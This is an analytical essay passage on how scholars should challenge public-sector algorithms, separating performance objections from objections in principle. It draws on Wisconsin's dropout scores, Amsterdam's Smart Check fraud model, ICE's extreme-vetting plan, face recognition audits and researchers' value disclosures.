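The comparison changes if the city pays for the model once and for the places every year. Over five years, the better model reaches 50 more people and the extra places reach 75 more. If the model needed no upkeep, the places would be better value only if they cost less than €18,000 a year, or €360 per place. Models do need upkeep, because people and records change, but a vendor can still use this arithmetic to make a respectable case for the model.

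Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, gave the comparison a general form, the prediction-access ratio:

PAR = gain from slightly wider access / gain from slightly better prediction

An agency should widen access if doing so costs less than PAR times as much as improving the prediction. The ratio is hard to work out because it requires knowing what would happen in two situations that do not exist yet.

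Perdomo calculated the ratio for some standard statistical models. If the benefit of a programme varies between people along a bell curve, the ratio is √R² / α, where R² is the share of that variation the model explains and α is the share of the population the programme can serve. With an R² of 0.04 and room for 2% of people, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.02, or 10. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone finds a job, the ratio is √(1 − R²) / α^(1/(1 − R²)), or about 58 for the same figures. The intuition is that if most people would gain from a programme, helping two of them usually does more good than searching carefully for the one who would gain most. Searching also reduces people's privacy, since the main way to improve such a model is to collect more facts about them.

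Many agencies care less about total benefit than about finding the people who are worst off. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) measures a system's value by the share of these people it finds. By this measure, better prediction matters most when predictions are almost uninformative, or when they are nearly perfect and the programme has exactly as many places as there are people in need. Between those extremes, adding places generally helps more. In the paper's theoretical model, room for one more percentage point of the population is worth more than an extra 0.01 of R² whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of people are in need, and the programme has no more places than people in need. To choose between the two, an agency also needs to find out what each costs.

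They tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that predicted how long each person would stay unemployed. Its R² was 0.15. About 150 in every 1,000 spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Advisers who used the model to pick 100 people in 1,000 would find about 42 of those 150, and advisers who picked 250 would find about 84. So 42% of the first 100 picked were at risk, but only 28% of the next 150, the same kind of decline as in the housing example. To find three-quarters of those at risk, advisers would have to see about 400 people in every 1,000.

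On the German data, a decision tree short enough to print on one sheet of paper lost only 1–8% of the complex model's value. An employment office could use this cheaper model, spend the savings on advisers and explain every decision to the jobseeker.

Both papers assume that flagging the wrong person does no harm, which limits how a scholar can use these results in a hearing. The assumption is roughly true of an unnecessary meeting with a job adviser but false of a fraud investigation, so the ratio doesn't justify hiring more fraud inspectors. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also count the people found rather than the people helped. If the training course is useless, spending on either a better model or more places is wasted.

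### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Schools are a good place to try the comparison, since extra tutoring rarely hurts anyone. By 2015 more than half of US public schools had an early warning system for pupils who might drop out. Wisconsin's ran from 2012 to 2023 and used over 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, race and family income. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that schools received a list of names twice a year, with each name marked green, yellow or red.

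The state gave its data and models to a team that included Rediet Abebe, first author of the 2020 paper on computing's roles. Their study, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), followed about 215,000 pupils in four year groups. The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Almost 97% of pupils marked low risk graduated from high school on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk.

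To find out whether a red (high-risk) label helped, the team compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Such pupils are nearly identical apart from the label, so the comparison works somewhat like a trial. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. That would be a large effect, roughly the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the plausible range ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, so the label may have had no effect.

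No one knows what the label led schools to do, either. The state recommended that they attend to high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state set no rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. The scores may even have worked against one of the state's aims, which was to narrow racial gaps. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had lower predicted chances than non-White pupils, so a school that started with the pupils at highest predicted risk would have reached the White pupils first.

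The team then trained a second model without data on individual pupils, using only facts about their schools and districts, such as size, spending, average test scores and local incomes. The state's system labelled about 11% of pupils high risk, so the researchers compared the riskiest 11% according to each kind of model. Of that group, 61% graduated on time when the model included individual facts, and 68% did when it used only school and district facts.

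Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. If tutoring adds 5 percentage points to the graduation chances of anyone who is not already near 100%, it does equal good in both groups. Their argument depends on that assumption, which a defender of individual scores could reasonably reject. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each school year, so each list would hold around 7,000 names. About 2,800 pupils on the individual list would fail to graduate on time, compared with 2,300 on the school-based list. If tutoring helps only pupils who would otherwise fail, and helps a fixed share of them, tutoring the pupils on the individual list would do about a fifth more good. But pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

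Targeting help by school overlooks struggling pupils in good schools, but it has advantages that accuracy figures don't measure. The state would not need a file on each child, and it could consider remedies that can't be given to one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Just five of Wisconsin's 500 or so high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, few enough for an official to visit them all.

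Perdomo and colleagues conclude that finding the pupils who need help is easy, so the main difficulty is finding help that works. They have much better evidence for the first claim than for the second, because they did not test whether extra money for those five schools would raise graduation rates. Their school-based list also came from a machine learning model, although they think simply ranking districts by their results would do nearly as well. They warn against applying the findings to places unlike Wisconsin, where rich and poor pupils mostly attend different schools.

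### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried to decide fairly which welfare applicants to investigate, which is harder than distributing tutoring fairly. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

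In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first look. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of the errors, save €2.4 million a year, and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The Amsterdam team was determined to avoid another scandal like the recent one in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

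The team chose a type of model whose workings people can follow and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. In its first test, in 2022, the model was still almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team then changed how much each past case counted in the training data, which removed most of the gap. According to Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model and its results, the city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged an equal share of each group. The team also tested the caseworkers by this standard and found them biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

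The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, the developers responded by removing variables that might discriminate and taking more care with personal data. These changes did not address the council's objection to running the experiment at all.

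The project's manager thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. The manager may be right, but officials are not well placed to judge what claimants will accept. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who do not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic guesses. Offering recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

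The pilot took place in 2023 and covered almost 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many applications had problems. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

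Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account, reporting that the final evaluation found fewer false alarms than under the old method but could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because, according to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council accepted his decision the following April. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the tool as out of use but still says that it assesses applications better than staff do.

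The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, discussed with a colleague whether the city could have used the money to hire people to contact residents in person. The total is only about €15 for each of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, though. If the forecast savings had been real, they would have covered it in three months.

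The larger loss was probably attention, since officials spent about four years on the question of whom to investigate. Meanwhile, claimants' advocates complained that benefits lagged behind prices, that recipients had to document every change in their lives, and that the city treated them with distrust. No version of Smart Check could have fixed these problems. Amsterdam could not have fixed all of them either, because national law limits what it can do and, according to a spokesperson, obliges cities to punish.

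Some alternatives that critics proposed also use technology. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, would rather look at the causes of discrimination than optimise a model afterwards, and suggests preventing fraud. A clearer application form might prevent some fraud, and it would also help people who make honest mistakes.

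Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that cancelling it was also a choice, since the city went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. This complicates the argument that the tool was a distraction, because the city measured its caseworkers' bias only when it was building the model and now seems less eager to address it.

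### Whether distraction really happens

Neither case shows that a tool displaced another remedy. Showing that would require evidence that officials were seriously considering a remedy and dropped it because of the tool. Nobody has shown that Wisconsin would have given more to its five worst-performing schools if it had never scored pupils. IJmker's remark was about what Amsterdam could have done with the money, and there is no sign that the city had such a plan and rejected it.

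The closest experimental evidence comes from climate policy. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything or costing them much, for example by signing households up for green electricity unless they opt out. Critics had long suspected that nudges weaken support for stronger measures, but in 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped to invent the idea of nudging, pointed out that they had no evidence. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* reports six experiments that three researchers then ran to look for some.

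In the first, 70% of participants would introduce a carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer. When they could also choose the green electricity nudge, support for the tax fell to 55%, although they were free to choose both. A nudge about pension savings did not have this effect, so the participants were not simply reluctant to pick two policies. The effect also appeared among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Their support for the tax was 76% when they were asked about it first and 59% when they were asked about it after the nudge.

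These were hypothetical choices in a survey, whereas a real carbon tax faces years of lobbying. The effect also varied, and in the last experiment it was about 10 points, small enough that chance could explain it. When the researchers in that experiment told people how little the nudge would reduce emissions, support for the tax rose from 60% back to 72%, and support for the nudge hardly changed. If the same holds for algorithms, a scholar could protect support for the rival remedy by stating the likely size of the tool's effect, without opposing the tool.

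Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could ask some county officials whether to fund 20 more social workers, and ask others the same question with a risk score as an additional option. If fewer officials in the second group funded the social workers, that would be evidence that the score distracted them. A harder but more convincing study would follow real budgets in counties that adopted a score and in similar counties that did not. Until someone runs such a study, scholars should tell officials only that a tool might distract them.

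### When computing makes the case for more

A tool can also strengthen the case for remedies that need no technology. Los Angeles ranks homeless people by need to allocate a small supply of housing. Virginia Eubanks criticised this "coordinated entry" system for treating housing as something to ration rather than a right. Yet Abebe and colleagues, citing her book, note that the mayor's January 2016 homelessness strategy drew on the system, and that subsequent policy changes put more money into low-income housing and services. The order of events does not prove that the rankings led to this spending, since anyone walking through the city could see the shortage. But a list of named people and their needs makes the shortage harder to dismiss than a general impression does.

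Scholars can also make this case mathematically. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that if a programme has room for a share α of the population and a larger share β is in need, even a perfect model reaches only α/β of those in need. With housing for 2% of people and 10% in need, that is one in five, and no gain in accuracy can house the rest. An official who sees this figure before buying a model has a reason to ask about building homes.

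Abebe and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Manduca, who wrote that many pressing social problems "cannot be solved by better allocating our existing sets of outcomes". Refugee matching, their most hopeful example, might add to those outcomes by sending families to towns where earlier immigrants who speak their language have done well.

Researchers can test whether matching helps families by comparing how matched and unmatched families fare. The hope that towns will then accept more refugees is a guess about local politics. Even if that guess is right, a willing town in the United States may get no more refugees, because the president sets the national limit each year. Matching would widen the debate most if its designers also asked the towns how many more families they would accept and published the answers.

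## Choosing between "it does not work" and "it should not be used"

A performance objection is that a tool does not do what its makers claim, while an objection in principle is that officials should not use it even if it works perfectly. Computing scholars make both kinds, often in the same letter, and an official can then respond only to the problems engineers know how to fix. When Amsterdam's Participation Council made something close to an objection in principle to Smart Check, the tool's developers replied as if the council had objected to its performance.

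Scholars can find out whether they object to a tool's errors or to its use by imagining that it worked perfectly. Someone who objects to a fraud score because it wrongly flags disabled people should be satisfied once it stops doing so. Someone who objects because the state searches the files of people it has no reason to suspect would still object if the score were always accurate, and might object more, since the agency would rely on it more.

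To make a performance objection, a scholar has to know what the vendor claims, how well the tool performs on people like those the agency will score, and whether a newer version has come out since the test. A big advantage of this kind of objection is that officials can accept it without sharing the scholar's politics. A minister who wants fewer immigrants and one who wants more can both see that a tool flags the wrong people.

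Arguing that a tool should not be used even if it works requires knowing what it would do to people, what rights they have, and what everyone would lose by giving it up. Technical training helps with part of this. A computer scientist can explain, for example, that a system looking for one face in a crowd has to scan every face in it. But a lawyer or someone the police have repeatedly stopped may have more to say about whether that intrusion is worth a few more arrests, which is not a technical question.

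A performance objection identifies what the vendor needs to repair and, unless the speaker says otherwise, implies that the repaired tool would be acceptable. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty warned of this in 2009, after watching opponents of surveillance cameras argue that the cameras were ineffective. In the passage that Abebe and colleagues quote, Haggerty suggested that the real nightmare might be surveillance that worked perfectly. When critics complain that a technology does not work, he wrote, "one wonders if they would be thrilled if it did." He suspected that the argument was helping to make the systems more capable.

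That was a suspicion, and camera makers already had plenty of commercial reasons to improve their products. Some critics also object to cameras only because they are useless, and would welcome ones that prevented robberies. A taxpayer who holds this view needs no further argument. Haggerty's warning applies to people who argue about performance because it seems more persuasive than their actual reason.

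### "Extreme vetting", 2017 to 2018

The best documented example began with President Trump's first travel ban, in January 2017. The order told agencies to assess whether each applicant was likely to become a "positively contributing member of society" and whether they intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts (Sharma, *The National Vetting Enterprise*, 2019). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people who break immigration law, already had a system that checked visa applicants against government databases and returned a red or green light for an officer to review. In the summer of 2017, it asked technology companies for software that would make such judgments by searching Facebook, Twitter and the rest of the internet. ICE expected the software to flag at least 10,000 people a year, according to Privacy International's *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement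 abandons machine learning to identify terrorists*.

Fifty-four experts in computing and related fields wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, on 16 November 2017 to oppose the plan. They pointed out that nobody had defined or measured a positive contribution to society. A program cannot predict an undefined trait, so its builders would have to choose a proxy. If they chose income, the software would favour bankers over nurses. They added that terrorism is so rare that even an excellent model would mostly flag innocent people. They concluded that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of the traits in question. The Intercept's *Trump's Extreme Vetting Software Will Discriminate Against Immigrants* (2017) reported that the signatories had ties to institutions such as Google, MIT and Berkeley.

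Nearly all of this concerned performance. On the same day, 56 civil rights and privacy groups sent their own letter, which made both kinds of objection. The *Coalition Letter to DHS Opposing Extreme Vetting Initiative* (2017) called the programme ineffective, discriminatory and a threat to free speech.

ICE dropped the machine learning requirement in May 2018. An official told the Washington Post that no "out-of-the-box" software could deliver the quality of monitoring the agency wanted, according to Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee and a critic of the plan, was glad that the agency "agreed with us", according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program* (2018). But Sharma notes that the department did not acknowledge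 the critics' concerns, and concluded only that the technology did not exist yet.

Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, asked whether officials had realised only that the software "doesn't exist now", or also that the idea rested on "a complete fantasy". ICE's next step suggests they had realised only that the software did not exist. In August 2018 it gave General Dynamics a $113 million contract that included 180 analysts to read the social media posts of people the department had identified as leads. Abebe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the programme "was later abandoned", but ICE had abandoned only the software. Using human analysts answered the objection that machines could not do the work, but it did not address the objection to the government reading immigrants' posts.

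It is hard to say how much the experts' letter contributed. ICE's stated reason resembles their argument, but it could have come from vendors who had no such product. The department's inspector general had also reported in February 2017 that four pilot projects using social media for screening had gone badly. Some could not confidently match accounts to applicants. Sharma adds that by publicly asking for a product that did not exist, ICE had shown the industry that it was a willing buyer.

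### The return of the screening

Almost seven years later, in early 2025, the State Department began an initiative called "Catch and Revoke" to find visa holders whose visas it might cancel. The UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which three labour unions filed in a federal court in New York, cites a report that officials are using AI to help them check what tens of thousands of people on student visas have posted on social media. The complaint also quotes an internal cable from March 2025 that made social media checks mandatory for student and exchange visas. The department extended the checks to skilled workers on H-1B visas in December 2025 and, according to IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026), to foreign journalists in October 2026.

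An order to check posts does not show how much of the checking is automated. For evidence of automation, the unions rely partly on press reports and partly on purchasing records. In one purchasing record, ICE justified buying a surveillance product by saying it could find patterns that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". The unions allege that the government's most advanced systems could process the online activity of all 55 million visa holders.

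The new screening is also an easier task than the 2017 plan, in which software was supposed to predict what kind of person an applicant would turn out to be. According to the complaint, officials now look for opinions that people have already expressed. The unions describe training material from March 2026 that instructs officers to weigh anti-American views heavily against anyone applying for a green card, which grants permanent residence. One example is a post showing a map of Israel with the name crossed out and replaced by "Palestine", which software can find without predicting who will contribute to society.

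The legal challenge therefore does not depend on whether the software works. The unions argue that punishing people for lawful opinions violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that the agencies have exceeded their powers. They say members have deleted accounts, avoided protests and given up leadership roles in the union. A more accurate system would make this worse, because people would have more reason to expect the government to find what they wrote.

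On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' case, finding that they have standing to sue, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union v. United States Department of State* records no relief for them so far. In a related case in July 2026, another federal judge, James Boasberg, blocked a visa policy aimed at foreigners whom the government accuses of censoring Americans, including researchers who study misinformation and content moderation. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which helped bring that case, reports that Boasberg found the policy unconstitutionally discriminates against one set of viewpoints. The unions sent the ruling to Hellerstein six days later.

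The experts of 2017 weren't wrong, and a delay of nearly seven years was worthwhile for everyone who applied for a visa in the meantime. But the withdrawal created no rule against using such software. When the software improved and a new administration wanted to use it, the reason ICE had given for stopping no longer applied.

### Better at recognising whom?

Face recognition followed a similar path, except that some critics noticed the danger early. In the 2018 audit Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test on the companies' improved versions, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

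This was about as successful as a performance objection can be. The auditors measured a specific fault and published it, and the companies responded within about a year.

In 2017, the programmer Nabil Hassein pointed out that making face recognition equally accurate for all races is a different project from restricting its use by the police. Abebe and colleagues credit him as the first, to their knowledge, to make this point publicly. If police already watch black neighbourhoods more closely than others, a system that recognises black faces better gives the police more power over the people who live there. On this view, it may be best to remove a bad algorithm without replacing it.

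Critics who argue only about accuracy can get drawn into long disputes over testing, as Amazon's response to the second audit shows. The audit had found that Amazon's product, which some police forces used, had an error rate of about 31% for darker-skinned women. Amazon answered that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, and that police should act only on matches the software rates at 99% confidence or higher. Both points had some merit, and each could have led to another year of testing. In 2019 a group of AI researchers published an open letter that defended the audit but also asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to police at all. Amazon paused police sales in June 2020, though other companies went on selling. The pause came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so nobody can isolate the effect of the letter.

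Virginia responded to the objection that face recognition is inaccurate by making accuracy a legal condition of its use. In 2021 the state barred local police from using the technology without specific permission from the legislature. A year later it gave them permission, on conditions that included a score of at least 98% in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, with little variation between demographic groups. Critics who objected only to inaccuracy then had no reason to oppose the change.

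By the middle of this decade, the best programs in NIST's tests could search millions of good-quality police photographs and miss the right person well under 1% of the time. But results vary widely between products, and security camera stills are much worse than police photographs. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image of the thief. Scholars who object to the technology's performance today therefore have to address the particular product, the pictures officers give it, and what officers do with a match. "Face recognition doesn't work on black people" was a fair summary of a real problem in 2018, but officials can now cite a test that contradicts it.

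Meanwhile, the uses of face recognition have multiplied. Hacked records, reported by the Guardian and summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, show that DHS hired three companies in May 2025 to develop phone attachments for scanning faces, irises and fingerprints. In July 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three individuals sued the government, alleging that DHS uses face recognition and other tools to record people who observe immigration raids and protests, and has taken away some observers' access to faster airport screening. They also say that DHS quietly withdrew its 2023 directive on face recognition.

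If those allegations are true, a mistaken match gets a stranger punished, and a correct one gets someone punished for lawfully watching the government at work. Only an objection in principle covers the correct matches. But that objection is to a particular use, and would not obviously apply to a hospital identifying an unconscious patient. Scholars who condemn the entire technology have to explain why the hospital should not use it either.

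### How objections expire

In 2017, the same year as the vetting letter, civil liberties advocates drew on computer science research in a published warning about software that analyses social media posts. They called these tools "technically infeasible" for tasks such as identifying fake news, removing extremist content or predicting who might become radicalised. They had good reasons to say so, because the programs of the time mostly learned from thousands of posts that people had labelled by hand. The programs did poorly in languages with few labelled examples and often misread slang, jokes and quotations.

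A language model can now apply a written policy to a post in any widely spoken language, consider the surrounding conversation and explain the result. It makes mistakes, and its explanation can sound better than the judgement behind it. Still, a scholar who tells a committee in late 2026 that computers cannot understand posts in context could lose the argument to anyone who demonstrates a model on their phone.

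A model can detect a post that repeats a familiar falsehood, but it still can't check a claim about an event that nobody has investigated. It can identify posts that praise an attack much more reliably than it can predict which of the thousands of people who write them will carry one out. Some objections to extreme vetting have likewise weakened, while others still hold.

| Objection | Position in late 2026 | What would end it |
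|---|---|---|
| Software cannot read posts in many languages and in context | Expired for most purposes | Better language models, which arrived |
| Nobody has defined a "positively contributing" person | Still holds | A definition, which would be a political choice |
| Terrorists are too rare to find by screening everyone | Still holds for mass screening | An enormous fall in false alarms, or a much narrower group to screen |
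| The state should not punish people for lawful opinions | Holds, and matters more as software improves | A change in people's values or in the law |

Experts can also wait for a forecast's date to pass. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050, as officials had once assumed. That November, a group of scientists asked her to retract the statement, which they called hype based on the words of technology executives, who profit when people believe such claims.

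By the end of 2026, AI had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. Someone could still dispute von der Leyen's forecast, because "human reasoning" is vague, but few people would now choose it as an example of hype. The scientists' complaint about her sources has held up much better, because a public official should not base a budget on what a company says about its own product, however the product turns out. Scholars who want their objections to last should criticise the evidence for a prediction and be much more careful about predicting the opposite.

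### One bias, several remedies

Even a correct and up-to-date objection to an algorithm's performance does not settle what officials should do. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, studied how people in and around Chicago interpreted bias in a program that forecasts where crime will happen. Researchers at the University of Chicago had published the program in 2022, and no police force was using it. Its developers also used it to examine the police, and found that when crime rose in wealthier areas, officers made more arrests there and fewer in poorer areas, even though crime in the poorer areas had not fallen. They suggested distributing patrols according to need.

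Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, including community organisers, academics, police officers and a county commissioner. Some academics and officials saw the bias as a reason to allocate patrols better. One police officer saw no bias to correct and said, "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." The leader of a group that helps people returning from prison took the bias as proof that the police should not use the program "in any way, shape or form". Others wanted to collect data on police misconduct instead, or to work on poverty and health.

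The interviews can't show how common each view is. Ziosi and Pruss, who say openly that they oppose such tools, approached 62 people and interviewed 18, several of whom had never heard of the program. The interviews still show that the same finding can support incompatible demands, and they suggest that people mostly interpreted the bias to fit what they already believed about the police. A scholar who publishes a measurement of bias without drawing a conclusion from it should expect a police chief to read it as a case for more patrols.

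One of the program's developers told the interviewers that they did not want police to use it directly to decide where to send patrols. But the code was open, and an officer in the same study was eager to get it.

### Giving up too much

Scholars can also do harm if they exaggerate a tool's limitations and officials believe them, as Abebe and colleagues warned about hate speech filters.

Oregon may be a real example. In 2022 the state stopped using an algorithm that helped its child abuse hotline decide which families to investigate, saying that it wanted to reduce disparities between them. A few weeks earlier, the Associated Press had reported research on racial disparities in the Pennsylvania tool that inspired Oregon's. Since then, the trials in Colorado and Northampton County have found that children did better when staff could see a score, with no sign that racial gaps grew. Oregon ran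 no such trial, so it cannot know whether the tool it dropped was harmful or would have kept children out of hospital. The trial results were not yet out when Oregon decided, and officials could reasonably have been cautious, but they would have learned more by testing their own tool than by reacting to a report about Pennsylvania's.

Outdated objections cause the same kind of loss. A benefits office that still believes a claim it remembers from 2017, that software cannot understand ordinary writing, may leave thousands of letters unread for weeks, when a language model could find the ones from people about to lose their homes. The office could use the model this way without letting it decide anything about those people.

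An objection in principle can also go too far. Saying that no government should ever use algorithms on poor people rules out the system Hans de Zwart proposed in Amsterdam, which would have looked for residents who were missing out on welfare. Scholars who name the use and the harm they object to can oppose using scores to choose whose homes to inspect while still supporting their use to get money to people.

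### Making both objections at once

A scholar who would accept a tool if it worked should object only to its performance and say what result would be good enough. The flaw in Georgia's ballot scanners needed a software update, and arguing about the politics of counting machines would only have delayed it.

Scholars who argue that a tool does not work, but would oppose it even if it did, should say both in the same statement, preferably stating the second objection before they discuss accuracy. The vetting letter could have said that no software known to its signatories in November 2017 could reliably interpret posts in the languages applicants use, and that this might change. It could then have added that no software could ever score an undefined trait, and that the signatories would oppose judging applicants by their lawful opinions however well a machine could read them. ICE could still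 have hired its 180 analysts, but nobody could have presented hiring them as an answer to the letter.

A letter that makes both objections may attract fewer signatures, because fifty-four experts can probably agree that a program will not work more easily than they can agree on immigration. An official may also suspect that people who dislike a tool on principle tested it unfairly. The best protection against that suspicion is to publish the test in enough detail for the vendor to repeat it, so that an official who rejects the scholar's values can still check the error rate.

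Evidence about performance can also support an objection in principle in court. US law forbids agencies to act arbitrarily, and the unions also allege arbitrary action. If an agency says it screens posts to find terrorists, but its software mostly finds students who criticise a war, those errors are evidence about the programme's real purpose.

Any claim about what a tool cannot do needs a date, the product's name and version, the test, and the result that would change the scholar's mind. The claim "AI cannot identify threats in Somali posts" will sooner or later be wrong. It is safer to write that a named model, tested in December 2026 on 500 Somali posts, missed 40 of the 100 that native speakers considered threatening, and that the scholar would withdraw the objection if a later version missed fewer than five. This gives the vendor a target, as Haggerty feared, so a scholar who doesn't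 want the vendor to reach it should not offer one.

Somebody also has to repeat the test, because an agency may buy a new version every few months while a letter criticizing the old one stays online for years under its signatories' names. If the new version passes, the signatories should say so publicly before the vendor does and explain which of their other objections still stand.

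## Stating one's own values in technical work

In most of the cases so far, scholars were criticising other people's tools. Abebe and colleagues' boldest claim was that scholars can limit misuse of their own work by acknowledging its political valence. Value disclosure is a researcher's open statement of the values and interests behind technical work. It can be a paragraph about who might be harmed, a licence that forbids some uses, or a public refusal to continue the work.

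Abebe and colleagues did not explain how a statement like this would restrain anyone. It could plausibly do so in three ways, all of which can fail.

### How a statement might restrain someone

Disclosing the values behind a model can remove its appearance of objectivity. Suppose the researchers who built a benefits fraud score write that they treated a needless investigation as four times as bad as a missed overpayment, which gives a threshold of 0.8. They add that someone who thinks the two are equally bad should use 0.5. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the lower threshold flags 300 instead of 100. A minister who wants 300 investigations can still have them, but can't say that the model required it. But the minister could quote the disclosure as evidence that the researchers favour claimants, and use it to dismiss their other findings, including error rates that don't depend on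 the weighting.

A statement can also show who made each choice. If a paper says that the agency chose the target variable, the researchers chose the data and the minister set the threshold, a journalist knows whom to ask about each. This works only if the statement is specific. "All models reflect human choices" is true of every model and doesn't identify who made the choices in this one. People who have to write a statement for every paper will often write something that general.

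Finally, authors can state in a paper which uses of their work they reject, so that a lawyer or legislator can quote them later. But the code usually circulates without that statement. An agency that buys a product a vendor adapted from a public repository may never learn that the paper exists.

### Two developers who objected

In a case ProPublica reported in 2016, Tim Brennan, the statistician behind COMPAS, testified about how courts were using its risk scores. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail. The judge saw Zilly's high risk score and imposed two years in state prison instead. On appeal, Zilly's lawyer called Brennan, who said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and disliked the idea of basing a decision on the score alone. The judge reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably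 have given that sentence without the score.

Brennan objected only half-heartedly to judges using COMPAS. He had founded the company that sold it, and he told the court that he had gradually softened about its use by judges. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep consulting the score at sentencing, provided it did not determine the sentence. The court also ordered that the reports judges receive include several warnings, including one that COMPAS was developed to help the corrections department with decisions after sentencing. Later judges were therefore told of the original purpose, but only because a court with authority over them put it in a document they had to read.

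Joseph Redmon objected more firmly but had less effect. Redmon was the lead creator of YOLO, a fast and very popular program for finding objects in images. The 2018 paper on its third version ended with a question about what people would do with such detectors and with concerns about surveillance and military use. It also noted that the US Navy's research office had helped to fund the work. In February 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore the military applications and privacy concerns. He had placed the code in the public domain, so other developers were able to release a fourth version that April without his permission, and many more have followed.

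### What researchers write when they have to

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper in 2020 to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed if the authors thought the question did not apply. Among theory papers, 25% opted out, compared with 2% of applications papers. Statements used words related to "positive" more often than words related to "negative", by 4.6 to 3.6 on average, though word counts are a crude measure of candor.

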